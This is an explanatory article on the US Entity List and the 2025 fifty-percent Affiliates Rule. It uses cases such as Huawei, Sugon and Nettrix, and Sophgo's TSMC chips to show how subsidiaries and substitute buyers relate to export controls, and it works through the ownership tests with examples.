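# Blacklisted Chinese companies, their subsidiaries and the 2025 US fifty-percent rule

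## The Entity List and why a subsidiary counted as a separate buyer

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals. Nobody may send them certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, a firm that sells screening data. It includes the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision.

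For most of the Entity List's history, the restrictions on a listed company did not cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries, which could go on buying unless BIS listed them too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule six weeks after it took effect, so the older approach applies again for now.

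### What BIS controls

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods and of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. *Part 734* of the regulations defines that jurisdiction, which covers everything physically in the United States, even goods passing through, and every item of US origin wherever it is now. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, what it is for or who will receive it. The Entity List requires a licence because of who will receive the item, so even an ordinary product can need one when the buyer is a listed company.

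Goods made abroad can fall under the EAR in two ways, one of which depends on their American content. A foreign product sold to China comes under US control if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for a few countries under the tightest restrictions, and there is no minimum for some items, including certain chipmaking machines.

The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which can reach a product with no American parts if it comes directly from specified US technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment does. The rule has several versions, some of which apply only to listed companies whose entries carry a particular footnote. Under those versions, a foreign-made item comes under US control if it meets the technical test and the seller knows that a footnoted company is a party to the deal, or that the item will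 go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. The buyer's identity can therefore decide whether US law applies. The same foreign-made chip may need a US licence when a footnoted company orders it, but fall outside those versions of the rule when an unlisted subsidiary orders it for its own products.

### What a listing does

Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will judge an application. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, reissued November 2025) explains that many entries cover every item subject to the EAR, while others cover only items on the Commerce Control List, the agency's catalogue of sensitive goods. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, a forwarding agent, the recipient or the end user. Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying, are mostly unavailable. Liability is strict, so an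 exporter that ships without a required licence has broken the rules even if it did not know who the buyer was, though its knowledge affects the penalty.

BIS usually judges applications under a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban but allows approval if the applicant gives BIS a good enough reason. According to a summary, *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a US House committee complained that BIS approved too many applications involving listed companies despite the presumption, and wanted the term to mean refusal in essentially every case. BIS can also relax its review policy while keeping the licence requirement. In January 2026 it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review of some advanced chips for exporters who met certain conditions, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026)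 recounts.

A listing is narrower than a general sanction. American companies may still buy from a listed company, and the EAR do not bar banks from wiring it money unless the payment is connected to an unlawful transaction. BIS keeps a separate Military End-User List of military buyers to whom exporters need a licence to ship specified items.

### How names go on and come off

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to address nuclear proliferation. Later rules broadened it, including one from BIS (2008) that allowed the government to list a party for conduct that involved no items subject to the EAR. Today the government can generally list a party if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Those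 facts must concern the party itself, so a general suspicion of its country or industry would not be enough.

The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a change, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. A majority can add a name, but removing or modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses a vote can appeal through two higher committees and finally to the President. A listed company may ask in writing to be removed, but the restrictions still apply while the committee considers the request.

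The voting rules make it much easier to add a company to the list than to remove one, since one unconvinced agency can hold up a removal. They are less useful for keeping up with a company that reorganises. The committee's regular reviews include research into whether a listed company's affiliates (companies connected to it by ownership) should also be listed, but each addition still needs its own proposal, vote and published rule.

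### The legally distinct standard

BIS calls its older approach the "legally distinct" standard. Under this standard, a listing restricts the named company and any related entity in the same country that is not legally distinct from it. The restrictions don't apply to a legally distinct affiliate unless BIS lists it separately.

A branch is the clearest example of an entity that is not legally distinct from the listed company. It is an office of that company, so any contract it signs is the company's contract, and the restrictions apply to it even if it trades under another name. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own registration, property and contracts, even if the parent owns every share. When it orders servers, the subsidiary is the legal buyer. By the same reasoning, the restrictions do not apply to the listed company's parent or sister companies either.

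The words "in the same country" matter too. In an example from BIS, a company listed under China has a sales office in Malaysia. The office is part of the listed company, yet before the Affiliates Rule the restrictions did not cover it unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the item was meant for the company in China. This odd result is less settled than the example suggests. In the guidance it reissued for the suspension, BIS tells exporters to apply a listed company's restrictions "regardless of their location" and treats branches as part of the company without mentioning borders. When the Affiliates Rule came in, the law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* that it could find the Malaysian example only in the rule's preamble, not in the regulations. An exporter with such a customer today would be wise to treat the office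 as restricted.

The old standard permits a subsidiary to buy for its own business, but it never allowed one to buy on its parent's behalf. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, ship, finance or otherwise service an item knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. A company that acts as an agent or front for a listed one is probably breaking the law, whether or not the listed company owns it. The same is true of a shell company, which has little or no business of its own. But a seller may not be able to tell whether an order is for the subsidiary's own use or for the parent.

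### Certainty against evasion

There was a respectable case for restricting only the named company. Lowe writes in *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, an essay for the policy group Silverado, that the approach was meant to identify the threat precisely, tell industry in advance whom to avoid, and spare the rest of a large trading relationship. Naming the exact company also strengthens the case for penalties when somebody sells to it anyway. The main benefit for exporters was that they could check each party to a sale against the government's Consolidated Screening List, which included every foreign party the Entity List restricted. Checking owners is slower and less certain, particularly when the companies are private, as BIS conceded when it made the change.

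Screening by name always involved more than checking for exact matches. BIS treats a near-match in name, or an address shared with a listed company, as a red flag that the exporter has to look into before shipping. Still, looking into one flagged customer is less work than tracing the shareholders of every customer.

BIS gave two reasons for abandoning the standard. First, it could enable diversion, the movement of goods to an unauthorised user or destination, because a listed company could set up new foreign companies and use them to deceive exporters. Second, BIS was frequently publishing further rules to name affiliates, after which the listed companies could create more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes a round of 36 additions in which some companies were listed because of the risk that they would pass goods to parties already on the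 list, including Huawei and Hikvision.

For the first reason, BIS described a risk but named no cases. The second is easier to check. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that BIS added names every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, but added none from October 2025 to late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. A standard that depends on naming each new buyer works only if BIS keeps adding names, and most of this eight-month gap fell within the suspension.

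### Company, group and project

Whether any of these rules works depends on what it is meant to stop, which could be a single legal entity, a whole corporate group or a targeted project.

The legal person is the single company that signs the contract and appears on the list, and it remains the same when its name changes. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. Koren and Spicher report that BIS had to modify the entry in 2022 and 2024 because Tenco kept taking new and apparently unrelated names. Tenco was legally the same buyer throughout, but an exporter searching for the old name would not have found it.

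A corporate group, meaning the companies under common ownership, can be far larger than the part of it on the Entity List. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the Affiliates Rule added controls on about 20,000 companies in China alone. Some companies in a group may have nothing to do with the conduct that led to the listing, so the rule lets the committee exempt affiliates that pose no significant risk of diversion.

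A targeted project is the whole activity that a government wants to slow, such as training a powerful AI model or developing an advanced chip. It consists of people, money, hardware and aims, which need not stay within one company or group. The engineers can move to a new employer, and a company with different shareholders can buy the machines and let the same team use them. Entity substitution here means replacing a restricted company with another that buys or works for the same project.

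The government lists a company because of its work on a project, but the restriction applies to the company as a legal person. Under the legally distinct standard, it covers only that company, while the Affiliates Rule extends it to majority-owned companies in the group. Neither rule restricts the project itself, though General Prohibition 10 can apply to another company that is merely buying for a listed one.

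### The rule's dates so far

- On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule took effect, a day before its formal publication.
- On 10 November 2025 BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put it on hold until 9 November 2026. This followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) notes.
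- On 9 November 2026 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

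## How another company can buy in place of a listed one

Entity substitution requires a company that is free to buy and is still tied to the listed company or to the project behind it. Shareholding is the easiest tie to write into a rule, but people, premises, money and customers can also connect the companies, even when no shareholding remains. The table sorts the forms of substitution by type of tie and gives the legal position of each under the "legally distinct" standard.

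| Form | Ties that usually survive | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary that BIS never listed | Shares, managers, often the name and premises | Lawful if it buys for its own business |
| An affiliate that changes its name or owner | People and customers; shares too if only the name changes | A new name does not free a listed company. An unlisted one may buy for itself whoever owns it |
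| A successor that former managers set up | People, premises, customers | Lawful unless it buys on the listed company's behalf |
| A partner with the same backers | Money and a common aim | Depends on who will use the goods and for what |
| A shell or other intermediary that resells | The order and the money behind it | Unlawful if a listed company is the real recipient and nobody has the required licence |

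Real cases often fit more than one row. The legal column covers only the Entity List. Since October 2022, the United States has also required licences for the most advanced AI chips going to any buyer in China, so a chip that an unlisted company could buy freely in 2021 could have required a licence in 2023.

### Huawei's affiliates in 2019 and 2020

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on 16 May 2019. It added 46 more affiliates on 19 August 2019 and another 38 on 17 August 2020, bringing the total to 152. The dates and the count for each round come from BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), and the total comes from Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020).

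The last batch covered 38 companies in 21 destinations, from Argentina to the United Kingdom. Of these, 34 had "Huawei Cloud" or "Huawei OpenLab" in their names, so BIS was mostly adding a line of business it had previously left out. For fifteen months, the legally distinct standard had allowed those cloud companies to buy American equipment for their own use without breaching Entity List restrictions. They remained tied to Huawei throughout, and most of the names showed it, but an exporter searching for "Huawei" would have missed Toga Networks in Israel.

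BIS found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei "would seek to use" these 38 companies "to evade the restrictions", but did not find that they had already bought anything for it. To support that belief, BIS cited a US indictment alleging that Huawei and affiliates acting for it had deceived the authorities to get round American law. Huawei pleaded not guilty. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, went further in the Commerce Department (2020) press release, accusing Huawei and its affiliates of having "worked through third parties" to obtain American technology, but the release does not identify those third parties.

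BIS has been more definite about purchases by companies linked to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It listed SMIC in December 2020. Four years later, its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) and a Beijing chip research centre. BIS wrote that both had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components, which risked supporting advanced chip production at the plants of listed companies. It did not call those purchases illegal. A research company can buy a machine for its own laboratory, never pass it on, and still help a sister company's factory with what it learns, so a limit to "its own business" is weak when that business is research for the group.

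By then BIS was listing the companies in a group almost one by one. The same December 2024 rule added 140 entities, including the toolmaker Naura Technology Group and companies with the Naura name in Beijing, Hefei, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xi'an. Even so, a subsidiary can stay off the list for years. Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of the listed server maker Inspur, was still unlisted in 2026, according to Asia Times.

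### A change of name, and a change of owner

Tenco, which changed its name several times, is the documented case of renaming. BIS first modified Tenco's entry three years after listing it, but purchases of controlled items under the new names needed a licence all along. BIS deals with renaming by adding aliases to entries, as it did in 2020 for Huawei and for Huawei Device in Dongguan.

Transferring an affiliate is harder to deal with, because the owner does change. BIS listed Sugon, a Beijing maker of servers and supercomputers, in June 2019. Sugon then owned 30 percent of the server manufacturer Suma. Asia Times reports that Sugon sold the whole stake that July to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua. Nie had been Sugon's senior vice president when Sugon went public in 2014. In China, a company's legal representative can bind it by signing for it, but need not own any of it. Suma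 remained part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body that Sugon also belongs to.

The sale ended the shareholding link between Sugon and Suma, but a former senior manager and a state parent still connected them. Selling the stake was lawful, and Suma, which was not yet listed, could buy for its own factory both before and after the sale. The timing suggests that the sale was a response to Sugon's listing, but that is an inference from the two events being a month apart. BIS listed Suma in March 2025, five years and nine months after it listed Sugon.

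### Sugon's former managers and Nettrix

In December 2019, six months after Sugon was listed, Qin Xiaoning founded Nettrix, another server maker. Until shortly before then, she had been a vice president of Sugon and had run its Systems Products Division. Two of her senior colleagues at Nettrix, Wei Bingqing and Zhao Lei, had also worked at Sugon for more than a decade. Asia Times estimates from public information that about 200 Sugon employees moved to Nettrix.

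Nettrix grew quickly. By December 2022 it had more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia, and in 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers built around graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

The New York Times investigated the company in August 2024. According to Asia Times's summary of the report, all of Nettrix's top executives had come from Sugon, the two companies still shared a complex in Kunshan, and procurement documents showed Nettrix selling to several of the same organisations. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research group that works from public records, supported the investigation by reviewing more than 100,000 procurement documents. It identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. This is good evidence of demand for the chips, but it does not show that Nettrix supplied all 12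 buyers.

Nettrix denied helping Sugon bypass American restrictions or belonging to a network connected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and said its sales broke no rules. Sugon said it had laid off hundreds of employees after its listing, which would innocently explain some of the shared staff. In February 2024 it had told investors that it did business with Nettrix but that neither held shares in the other. Nettrix has never published a list of its shareholders, so outsiders cannot check this.

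One company record shows a financial connection between Qin, Nie and former Sugon president Li Jun. In July 2022, Hygon, a chip designer that BIS listed alongside Sugon in 2019, published a prospectus naming the three as partners in an investment vehicle that held 12.86 percent of Hygon. Qin's share amounted to about 0.14 percent of Hygon. The three therefore shared an investment well after Qin had left Sugon. Asia Times also describes Li and Nie as still Qin's bosses, but a joint holding in a third company cannot establish that.

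Nettrix's purchases would have been unlawful if it was buying on Sugon's behalf, or if it bought chips without a licence when any Chinese customer needed one. Hiring Sugon's people did not make the purchases unlawful. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, five years and nine months after it listed Sugon. By then Nettrix had been trading for over five years.

Nettrix may have a successor of its own. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* examined Changkuai, a newer company that also markets servers, and found the same three names on each of ten patent applications. Those names also appear on patents from Sugon and Nettrix. One shared name could be a coincidence in China, but three are unlikely to be. The websites of Changkuai and Nettrix also describe their servers in almost identical words. However, the patents only identify inventors, so they don't show who funds Changkuai or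 where its servers go.

### Chip plants and toolmakers around Huawei

US restrictions cut Huawei off from foreign factories that could make its best chips, so it came to depend on building up chip production inside China. In its rule of 2 December 2024, five and a half years after listing Huawei, BIS listed ten companies because they posed a "significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's part in that effort. They include the chipmaker SwaySure, the toolmaker SiCarrier, Si'En Qingdao and Shenzhen Pengxinxu. (Pengxinwei, a chip plant also known as PXW, is a different company and is not among the ten.)

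BIS named no shareholders in its reasons, and it did not accuse the ten companies of having bought anything for Huawei. It described a common aim, which may or may not come with shared funding. The Hygon partnership is a better-documented case of shared backers, though it concerns a different group. The record also lacks the companies' own side, since BIS can list a company without a hearing.

Before December 2024, what such a plant made mainly determined whether it could lawfully buy equipment. A separate rule already required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knew it would be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility making advanced ones. A plant making older chips faced no such general requirement. BIS therefore attached a footnote to the new entries for SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En that also brings specified foreign-made items, including chipmaking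 machines, under US control.

BIS listed Huawei's named affiliates in three to fifteen months, but took five and a half years to list these ten companies. Part of the difference may be that some of the ten were not yet operating in 2019. But a company linked only by a shared project also takes longer to identify, and a chip plant can use that time to install more machines. A listing can cut off spare parts and servicing, but it does not take back machines the plant already has. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China raised this worry about Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai chipmaker that was reportedly preparing an advanced production line and was not on the list. The committee argued that Huali may have all the tools it needs by the time governments agree to restrict it.

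### Shells and resellers

A shell company has the weakest link to the final user, often only an order and a payment. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips to China through a California company, ALX Solutions. According to the House committee's account of the case, at least 21 shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia, while the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the stated users. In another case, prosecutors accuse Liaw, a business development executive at the American server maker Supermicro, of helping to route servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case.

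C4ADS (2026) found smaller purchases in procurement records, which show that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

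These cases only partly fit entity substitution. Exporting the advanced chips to China required a licence whoever the buyer was, so a shell company could be hiding the destination rather than a listed company. There is therefore often no first listing from which to measure a delay. If the allegations are true, the exports were unlawful even without a change to the ownership rules.

### Sophgo and the chips TSMC made

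Sophgo, the most consequential of these cases, was a Chinese chip designer with offices in several cities, not a shell company. Verdict connects it with Bitmain, a supplier of bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo ordered chips from Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, or maker of chips to other companies' designs. Because TSMC's factories use American technology, US rules barred it from making chips for Huawei without a licence, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

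In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC inside. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it matched one Sophgo had ordered, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of the seven-nanometre generation or newer that could be used for AI.

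Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the matching design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) at roughly $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which fits the rules' maximum fine of twice the value of the offending transactions. The chairman still described the penalty as only a possibility in his letter.

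Sophgo denied in October 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, was committed to obeying the law and was cooperating with the investigation. TSMC may have been sincere, since a foundry may believe that its customer is the designer who placed the order. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the match between the chip it ordered and the one in Huawei's processor, though the match alone does not establish who arranged the transfer or what Sophgo knew when it ordered.

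The committee chairman called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" in a letter, and the committee's April report discusses the case under the heading of shell companies. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 16 companies in the Sophgo group, 14 in China and two in Singapore, with effect from 16 January 2025. BIS's reasons included their contribution to advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, their sales to Chinese public security bodies and a "risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that Huawei owned or directed them. None of the public accounts of the case reports a Huawei shareholding either, so Huawei and Sophgo appear to have been linked by the order and the goods.

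BIS listed Sophgo five years and eight months after Huawei, but only about three months after TechInsights' discovery. Once somebody had physical evidence, BIS could act fairly fast. The notice was still inconsistent about names, calling one of the 16 companies Chengdu Suanfeng in one paragraph and Chengdu Suanze in the entry itself.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) states that Huawei's Ascend chips were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls" and warns companies everywhere that using the 910B, 910C or 910D without authorisation may itself be a violation. One possible ground for finding the production unlawful is Huawei's part in the transaction. Another is the chip's design, from which Heim judged that TSMC should not have made such a chip for any company headquartered in China. This second ground would apply even if Sophgo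 had been the true customer.

### Checking the chip as well as the customer

If a foundry relied on its customer's word, the customer could deceive it about who would receive a chip and how powerful the chip was. BIS responded on 15 January 2025, the day it announced the Sophgo listings, with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. The rule required foundries and packaging companies, which assemble finished chips, to presume that a chip made with a process of 16 nanometres or smaller was a restricted AI chip.

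They could overcome that presumption in three ways, which BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) sets out:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

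The last two routes would have been useful against a company like Sophgo. On the public evidence, an exporter who traced its shareholders would have found owners linked to Bitmain, not Huawei. Counting transistors doesn't require knowing who owns the company. BIS also tightened reporting requirements for newer customers who might divert chips.

The House committee objected in April 2026 that an unapproved Chinese designer could still have a chip made abroad by keeping it just under 30 billion transistors and leaving out high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI processors need). It argued that such a chip could still exceed the performance limits. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrowed these routes by giving foundries fewer ways to clear chips for designers in China and other restricted destinations. The rule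 mainly concerns companies that rent computing power abroad.

TSMC then told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people Reuters interviewed for The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its seven-nanometre process until that week. TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

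## What the fifty-percent rule says and how to apply it

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter has to check a foreign customer's shareholders as well as the customer itself. If listed companies own at least half of the customer, a sale to it needs the same licence as a sale to those owners. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. When the suspension began, BIS scheduled the same provisions to return when it ends, so exporters still have to plan around the September 2025 text.

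BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) says the Entity List had previously "completely excluded" every company not named on it. *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS's New Affiliates Rule* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls that claim highly misleading because BIS had long warned exporters about affiliates, and the authorities had investigated companies, including the firm's clients, for dealing with unlisted affiliates. The real change is that ownership alone is now enough to require a licence, whatever the exporter knows about where the goods will end up.

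### The test

The rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, extends a listed company's restrictions to a foreign company if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". Stakes held by an unlisted company also count if the rule already restricts that company because of its own owners.

Ownership of exactly 50 percent is enough, so the rule covers a 50-50 joint venture between a listed company and an unrestricted partner. The words "in aggregate" mean that exporters add together the stakes of several listed owners, which is known as aggregation. Owners that are restricted but not listed themselves also count, so restrictions can pass down a chain of companies, which is known as the cascade. For the restrictions to apply, BIS does not have to find that the affiliate did anything wrong, vote on it or publish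 its name.

In practice, an exporter with a chart of the customer's owners can apply the test like this:

1. Mark every company on the chart that BIS has listed.
2. For each unmarked foreign company, add up the percentages that marked companies own in it.
3. If the total is 50 or more, mark that company too.
4. Repeat until there are no more companies to mark.

An unlisted foreign company X is restricted if Σ s(Y, X) ≥ 50, where s(Y, X) is the percentage of X that shareholder Y owns and the sum covers only shareholders that are themselves restricted. *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, uses this method and explains that exporters calculate ownership separately at each level.

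### BIS's worked example

BIS illustrates the rule with four companies. Company A is on the Entity List, and its entry requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Company B is also on the list, but its entry requires a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides each application on its merits. Company C is not on the list, but A owns 35 percent of it and B owns 15 percent.

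Neither A nor B has a majority of C, but their stakes add up to 50 percent, so the rule covers C. The test does not require A and B to belong to the same group or to act together. Exporters dealing with C must follow A's terms because they are stricter. BIS points out that A's terms would still apply if the stakes were reversed, with B holding 35 percent and A holding 15.

C owns 50 percent of Company D. Because C is now a restricted owner, the rule also covers D, whoever owns the other half. D is subject to the same terms as C unless it has another listed owner with stricter ones. If profits are divided according to shareholdings at each level, A would ultimately receive only 17.5 percent of D's profits and B 7.5 percent.

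### Why the percentages are not multiplied

A company's economic share in another, meaning the part of the profits that eventually reaches it, shrinks at every step down a chain of ownership, but the restrictions do not weaken. In a hypothetical example that is not from BIS, a listed chipmaker owns 50 percent of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns 50 percent of a server maker in Malaysia. The chipmaker's economic share in the server maker is only 25 percent, but the rule covers the server maker in full because the holding company, which is itself restricted, owns half of it. If the server maker owned half of a fourth company, the chipmaker's economic share there would be 12.5 percent, and the rule would cover that company too.

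BIS copied this approach from the Treasury's sanctions rule. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a law-firm briefing, reports that the Treasury compares it to a light switch, since a company is either restricted or not. Davis Polk also gives an example in which the method misses a company mostly owned by a listed one. Listed company A owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. A's economic share in C is about 69 percent (40 plus 49 percent of 60). But B is one point short of being restricted, so its 60 percent does not count, and A's own 40 percent is not enough to restrict C.

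The Treasury would not treat C as blocked. Davis Polk expects BIS to reason similarly, because BIS wrote that it was adopting the Treasury's rule, but notes that BIS's published FAQs do not explicitly repeat the point. But someone could read "directly or indirectly" to include the 29.4 percent of C that A holds through B. Until BIS settles the matter, an exporter takes a risk by treating C as outside the rule.

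A listed company can also own large parts of many firms without bringing any of them under the rule. Suppose, in another example that is not from BIS, that a listed company owns 49 percent of each of ten firms and unlisted investors own the rest. The rule covers none of the ten, because aggregation only combines different owners' stakes in the same company. If a second listed company bought 1 percent of one firm, that firm would reach 50 percent and become restricted, but the other nine would not. The ten firms could also set up an eleventh together, and it would be unrestricted too, although 49 percent of its profits would ultimately go to the listed company.

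Sugon used to own 30 percent of Suma. Even if it had kept that stake, the stake alone would have been too small to bring Suma under the fifty-percent rule.

BIS treats a significant minority stake in a company as a red flag even when it is below the 50 percent threshold, and the End-User Review Committee can still list the company by name if it has grounds. BIS also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. When it extended the suspension in November 2026, BIS wrote that it would consider the comments in later rulemaking, so the threshold could change.

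### The strictest owner's terms apply

When restricted owners on different terms together hold at least half of a company, BIS applies its "rule of most restrictiveness". Sales to the company are then subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of these owners, however small that owner's stake.

*BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson, 2025) gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a firm on the Military End-User List and 10 percent by a firm on the Entity List. The Military End-User List requires licences only for specified items, but the company would face the broadest restrictions that apply to its 10 percent owner. Troutman Pepper Locke calls such outcomes odd and suggests they may be good cases for an exclusion.

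The principle also applies to licence exceptions. JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station, is eligible for an exception covering certain government-related exports. An exporter can use the same exception for a company that Integral half owns, if the export meets all the conditions. But the exporter cannot use it if the company's restricted owners also include a listed company that is not eligible for the exception.

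The principle covers which items need a licence, which exceptions are available and how BIS reviews applications. In BIS's example, A's terms are stricter than B's in both respects described, so the exporter follows A's. The example doesn't settle what happens when one owner's entry covers more items but another's has a stricter review policy. The principle's wording suggests applying the strictest version of each, which would restrict the affiliate more tightly than either of its owners.

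### Combining the rules on foreign-made goods

The Affiliates Rule also extends the foreign direct product rules that apply to companies with certain footnotes in their entries. These rules now cover an unlisted subsidiary, even when it orders for its own products, if restricted companies own at least half of it and one of those owners has a relevant footnote.

For foreign-made goods, exporters combine the owners' rules. In BIS's second example, Company E owns 35 percent of Company G and has a footnote for Russian and Belarusian military end users and their suppliers. Company F owns 15 percent of G and has a different footnote, the one Huawei entities carry. The two footnotes bring different foreign-made goods under US control, so an exporter selling to G has to check a product against both sets of criteria and needs a licence if the product meets either.

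Kaniecki and colleagues point out that if a customer has already reached the threshold, even a negligible Huawei stake could subject foreign-made products to US licensing. Suppose a listed company with no footnote owned 60 percent of a customer and a footnoted Huawei company owned 1 percent. The 60 percent stake would bring the customer under the rule, and the 1 percent stake would add Huawei's foreign direct product rule, which can cover goods that have never been in the United States. Without the larger stake, Huawei's 1 percent would not add that rule.

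### Military users, sanctioned parties and foreign offices

BIS applied the same test to two other groups, the first of which is the Military End-User List. A foreign company falls under the rule if companies on that list own at least half of it, even if it has no military business of its own. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS's published answers make no exception for hospitals and medical centres, so a military organisation's hospital could be restricted even if it treats only civilians.

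BIS also restricts unlisted buyers that meet a general definition of a military end user. The Affiliates Rule does not extend to a company just because an unlisted military end user owns it, unless the company meets the definition itself. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the vast majority of military end users are unlisted, so the rule changes less for military end users than it appears to.

The second group consists of certain people and companies on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, whose property it has frozen. BIS requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the Treasury listed them under certain programmes concerning Belarus, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, drug trafficking and organised crime. In 2024 BIS had told exporters to use the legally distinct standard for these parties, so this part of the rule reversed recent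 guidance.

Stakes held by companies on any of the three lists are added together. In Davis Polk's example, a company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a firm and a company on the Military End-User List owns 20 percent, so the rule covers the firm. BIS's rule is stricter than the Treasury rule it is modelled on, because the Treasury generally adds together only the stakes of owners under the same kind of sanction. A stake held by a sanctioned owner outside the named programmes does not count towards the 50 percent.

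The rule also gave every listing worldwide effect. Previously, only three entities on the Entity List were subject to a worldwide licence requirement, according to the Federal Register notice. With the rule in force, a company listed under China is restricted at its offices in every foreign country, and so are its half-owned affiliates, so a group cannot avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore or Germany.

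### Where the restrictions stop

The Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies, so it does not restrict a company incorporated in California, even if a listed Chinese company owns every share. Other export rules still apply to the Californian company, including any licence requirement for sending American goods to its listed parent.

The regulation does not explicitly cover a listed company that owns a foreign business through an American subsidiary. The American company is not restricted, so a strict step-by-step calculation would stop there and leave the foreign business unrestricted. On a second reading, the foreign business is restricted because the listed company still owns it indirectly, and the test counts indirect ownership. The second reading better fits BIS's aim of stopping diversion, and an exporter would be unwise to rely on the first.

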